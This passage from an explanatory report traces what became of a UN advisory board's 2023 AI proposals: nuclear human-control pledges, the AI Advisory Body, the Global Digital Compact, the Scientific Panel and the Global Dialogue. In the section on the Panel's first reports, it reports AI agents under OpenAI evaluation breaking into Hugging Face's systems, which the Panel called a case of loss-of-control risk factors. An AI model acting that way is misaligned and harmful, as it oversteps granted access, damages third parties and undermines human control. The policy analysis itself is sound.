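The Board also asked governments to consider a global ban on "non-human controlled nuclear weapons platform launches", so that no machine could start a nuclear attack by itself.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised, in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States made similar promises in their own defense policies that year. The Board acknowledged that it was building on the commitments of "some Member States" and cited Britain's strategy for military AI. It added the idea of extending the promise to every country through a ban.

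The three powers' wording covers a danger that the Board's does not. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with a few minutes to decide ordered a counterattack, the Board's ban would not apply, because a human controlled the launch. The three powers' wording at least covers the warning system, because it includes the word "informing". The Board separately proposed a commission of scientists to identify the most likely paths to nuclear war. That commission could have studied this problem, but the Board did not mention AI when describing its work.

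The Board did not explain how anyone would check compliance, either. It wanted "full and independent verification" of a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but asked for nothing similar here. Checking would probably mean letting outsiders examine the software that controls nuclear forces, which governments guard very closely. More modestly, Gowan suggested that the UN give states a place to start talking about AI in nuclear weapons systems, which might lead to non-binding "rules of the road".

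The most important step since then came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and provides no way to check compliance. It brought China closer to the position of the three Western powers, but Russia has made no comparable promise. Neither Washington nor Beijing credited the Board, and governments had left the subject out of the Pact two months earlier.

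The General Assembly took up the issue in December 2025 with a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though human control was already American policy. A state may evidently commit itself to human control and still not want the Assembly to set the terms. That is a bad sign for a binding global ban, which would need the nuclear powers to join.

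Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's account was broader: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's version would cover far more weapons than the 2024 Lima commitment, but that commitment is still more precise about nuclear weapons.

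## How much of the AI plan reached the Pact for the Future and the UN's AI bodies?

By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on how to govern it. Both resemble parts of what the Board asked for in April 2023. But governments had not agreed on a timetable for common AI standards, and they had created neither the Digitalization Commission nor a fund for research on existential risks.

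### Guterres's response in May 2023

Guterres took up the Board's digital proposals within weeks. He set out his plans for an agreement on digital cooperation in the UN's *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a policy brief for the governments preparing the Summit of the Future. He asked them to consider the Board's proposed fund for existential risks and its proposed Global Data Compact, crediting the Board with both. He also went further than the Board on funding, suggesting that governments might require a minimum share of AI investment to go toward governance and keeping AI systems aligned with human values.

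He was less interested in the Digitalization Commission. He noted that the Board had proposed it, but put forward his own annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which would do some of the same work. The Forum would review progress and share information, but would not "seek to negotiate outcomes". If governments had chosen it over the Commission, no body would have hosted the talks on AI standards that the Board had proposed.

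Guterres wanted a separate advisory body on AI, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It could recommend "options for internationally agreed measures and standards", which was close to the purpose of the Board's dialogues. He did not credit the Board with this idea. The UN AI Advisory Body later traced its origin to his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of 2020, two years before he appointed the Board.

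### Seven recommendations

Guterres launched the AI Advisory Body in October 2023, with members from 33 countries, according to the UN. The body consulted more than 2,000 people and published an interim report that December. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024, three days before the Summit adopted its agreements. Governments had already been negotiating for months, so the body's earlier work probably influenced them more than its final report did.

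The group made seven recommendations:

1. **A scientific panel** to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and to issue extra reports when new risks appeared.
2. **A policy dialogue** twice a year, where governments and others could compare their rules and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.
3. **A standards exchange** to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and to find gaps.
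4. **A capacity development network** to train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data.
5. **A global fund for AI** to help pay for computing power, testing tools and shared data where these were lacking.
6. **A data framework** with common definitions and principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. **A small AI office** in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

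The third recommendation dealt with the lack of shared definitions, the problem at the center of the Board's AI plan. The Board had been right about this problem. Three major groups of standards organizations had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", and there were now many more standards to reconcile. The AI Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from these groups by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018.

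The AI Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency. It thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce rules, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Hausenloy and Dennis had given similar advice a year earlier, when they proposed starting with norms. Under this approach, governments might create an agency only after the danger that justified it had appeared.

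### A superstructure over existing networks?

Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought that even this plan gave the UN too much to do. After a draft of the final report leaked in July 2024, he objected in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) that the UN would become a "superstructure" over work that other groups were already doing. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies had agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and several countries had set up institutes to test new models. Kerry argued that small groups of like-minded countries could act faster than 193 governments with very different interests, and that if one group stalled, others could continue.

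Kerry also doubted that the UN could copy the IPCC, the climate panel the Board had taken as a model. Climate scientists have long records of the weather, whereas only a relatively small group of experts has access to most of the data about AI. He wanted the UN to concentrate on helping poorer countries use AI. He accepted that a UN office might be useful if it helped others cooperate and did not make policy.

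The AI Advisory Body argued that the existing groups left out most of the world. It examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while only the G7 members had joined all seven. It also argued that a small group of governments could not handle cross-border AI incidents alone.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), at New York University, argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that only the UN could bring all governments together with the companies and the people affected. They conceded that the G7 and the OECD could move faster on technical standards, but argued that rules written by small clubs would reflect the power of the few countries and companies that already lead in AI. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries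 have no such centers.

The figure of 118 may be misleading. The sample left out UNESCO's worldwide recommendation on AI ethics, and Kerry listed about twenty Global South countries that took part in at least one of the other efforts. Still, most countries had little say in them.

Kerry's argument about speed has also held up only in part. He cited an executive order by Joe Biden and a bill before Canada's parliament as evidence that existing efforts were having an effect. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bill lapsed the same month. Smaller groups can act quickly, but a change of government can undo their work just as quickly. The UN is also vulnerable to such changes, as the United States showed a year later.

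### What governments agreed at the Summit

On 22 September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future by consensus, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the details to later negotiations. They asked Guterres to propose a UN office for digital cooperation, which opened in January 2025 as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They called on standards organizations to work together but did not create a standards exchange, which was closer to Kerry's view than to the AI Advisory Body's.

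Governments also asked Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for "artificial intelligence capacity-building", taking into account the AI Advisory Body's proposed fund. That fund is easy to confuse with the Board's, partly because both bodies used the abbreviation "HLAB", the AI Advisory Body in a presentation about the Compact. The Board's fund was for existential risks, whereas the later one was mainly meant to give more countries the means to develop and use AI. The later fund could have paid for some safety tools, but a country could also have received money from it for computers without doing any work on catastrophic risk.

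The Board's data compact did only slightly better. Governments asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance, whose recommendations might include common principles. This kept the issue under discussion but did not commit anyone to the Board's goal of adopting principles by 2030.

### The 2025 resolution

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the two new AI bodies eleven months later, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel publishes one main report a year, plus shorter briefs as it sees fit.

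The reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a risk but cannot tell governments what to do about it. It reviews existing research and has no power to test models or make companies hand over their results, and the Board's plan did not include these powers either.

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, not twice a year as the AI Advisory Body had recommended. Governments, companies and civil society can take part, but they do not negotiate there. The two co-chairs write a summary. The resolution lists seven topics for discussion, from safety to open-source software, but does not mention sharing information about AI incidents.

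Neither body may deal with military AI, which the Board had discussed together with civilian AI.

Governments provided no new money from the UN's regular budget. They told Guterres to support both bodies from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. They may reconsider this arrangement when they review the Global Digital Compact, in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These consultations are the closest equivalent to the Board's timeline, but they cover what to discuss rather than which standards to adopt.

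### The United States votes no

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States insisted that the General Assembly vote on appointing the Panel's members. Guterres had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN. By the UN's account, the United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and 2 countries abstaining.

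The American vote could not stop the Panel, but without US support the Panel may find it harder to get information from the several leading AI companies based in the United States. Four of its 40 members still had their main jobs at large American technology companies, as Tony Oweke noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He worried that this could weaken the Panel's independence, since some of these companies had faced accusations of suppressing unfavorable research.

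Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalled that those countries had wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The Board had expected a new commission to bring the UN's agencies together. Instead, the agencies' competition for money and mandates made governments distrust them, so governments did not put the new digital office in sole charge of supporting the Panel.

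Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the Scientific Panel needs no such approval and reports far more often. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but governments may find it easier to ignore findings they had no part in writing.

### The Panel's first reports

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members wrote their first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in about three months and released it on 1 July 2026. They warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). They also said that governments face a dilemma, because by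 the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

Bengio was blunter about the largest risks, saying science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Board gave a similar warning in 2023.

In September the Panel used its power to publish shorter briefs. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) described this as a real case in which an AI system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control,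 but it concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

The brief appeared within months of the incident, far sooner than an IPCC report could have. But Oweke had pointed out in June that such briefs go through less scientific review than the annual report. The Panel also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, an idea the Board had urged governments to adopt three years earlier.

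### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres called for a global mechanism to govern AI and said any agreement must put safety first, especially for children. Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They also called for an inclusive system of global governance. The meeting was not intended to set rules and did not set any.

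Governments wanted to discuss AI but were finding it harder to agree on the UN's role. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's annual debate that September, compared with five in 2022. On 25 November, a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft supported the Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's role in discussing civilian AI.

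The divided vote reflected concerns about procedure, technology and funding rather than opposition to the new bodies. The European Union complained that the draft would influence a separate UN digital process before governments had properly discussed it, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the draft favored particular technologies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, which is meant to include them and is planned for New York in May 2027.

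### Proposal and outcome

| Proposal | What the Board wanted in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI timeline | A promise at the Summit to set a timetable for a global AI architecture | Dates for meetings and a review, but none for common standards |
| UN dialogues | Talks with companies and civil society that would produce definitions and standards | A yearly Global Dialogue that does not negotiate |
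| Scientific assessment | Regular reports on AI from Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board, and IPCC-style reviews of digital development | A Scientific Panel of 40 experts that reports on AI every year |
| Digitalization Commission | A forum to set the digital agenda, with members other than states | Not created; a UN office coordinates digital policy |
| Existential-risk fund | An optional fund for research and preparedness | Not created; the later plans for a fund were for capacity-building |
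| Data compact | Non-binding principles, adopted before the end of 2030 | Not adopted; governments asked for a working group on data governance |

The closest match is scientific assessment, where governments went beyond the Board's AI recommendation. The Scientific Advisory Board that Guterres set up in 2023 covers science and technology in general, while the Scientific Panel works only on AI.

### How much came from the Board?

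The Board's influence is clearest in Guterres's brief of May 2023, where he credited it with proposing the existential-risk fund, the data compact and the Digitalization Commission, none of which governments adopted.

The proposals that succeeded have been traced to sources other than the Board. Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and the Global Digital Compact in 2021. In their 2025 resolution, governments cited the Pact and five earlier resolutions, but not the Board. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces its creation to the Global Digital Compact. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* traced it to the AI Advisory Body, and Camelli and de Mooij traced it further back, to *Our Common Agenda*. None of these accounts mentions the Board.

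Governments did not credit the Board for the Panel or the Dialogue. UN documents often leave out the origins of an idea, so this omission alone would prove little, but governments did name the AI Advisory Body in the Compact when they drew on its proposal for a fund.

The Board and the AI Advisory Body had no members in common. The AI Advisory Body had a stronger personal link to an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation, whose 2019 report led to the 2020 roadmap. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology, helped lead that panel's staff, then later sat on the AI Advisory Body and spoke at the first Global Dialogue. This work began before the Board existed and continued after it had finished.

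UNU-CPR drafted the Board's report, so it had the most reason to claim credit for the Compact's AI provisions. In the United Nations University's *Summit of the Future*, it listed its support for the Board and its follow-up papers on AI and data, but did not claim that any of those provisions came from this work. It also discussed AI with the diplomats who had led the Compact's negotiations, but only on the eve of the Summit, when there was little time left to change the text.
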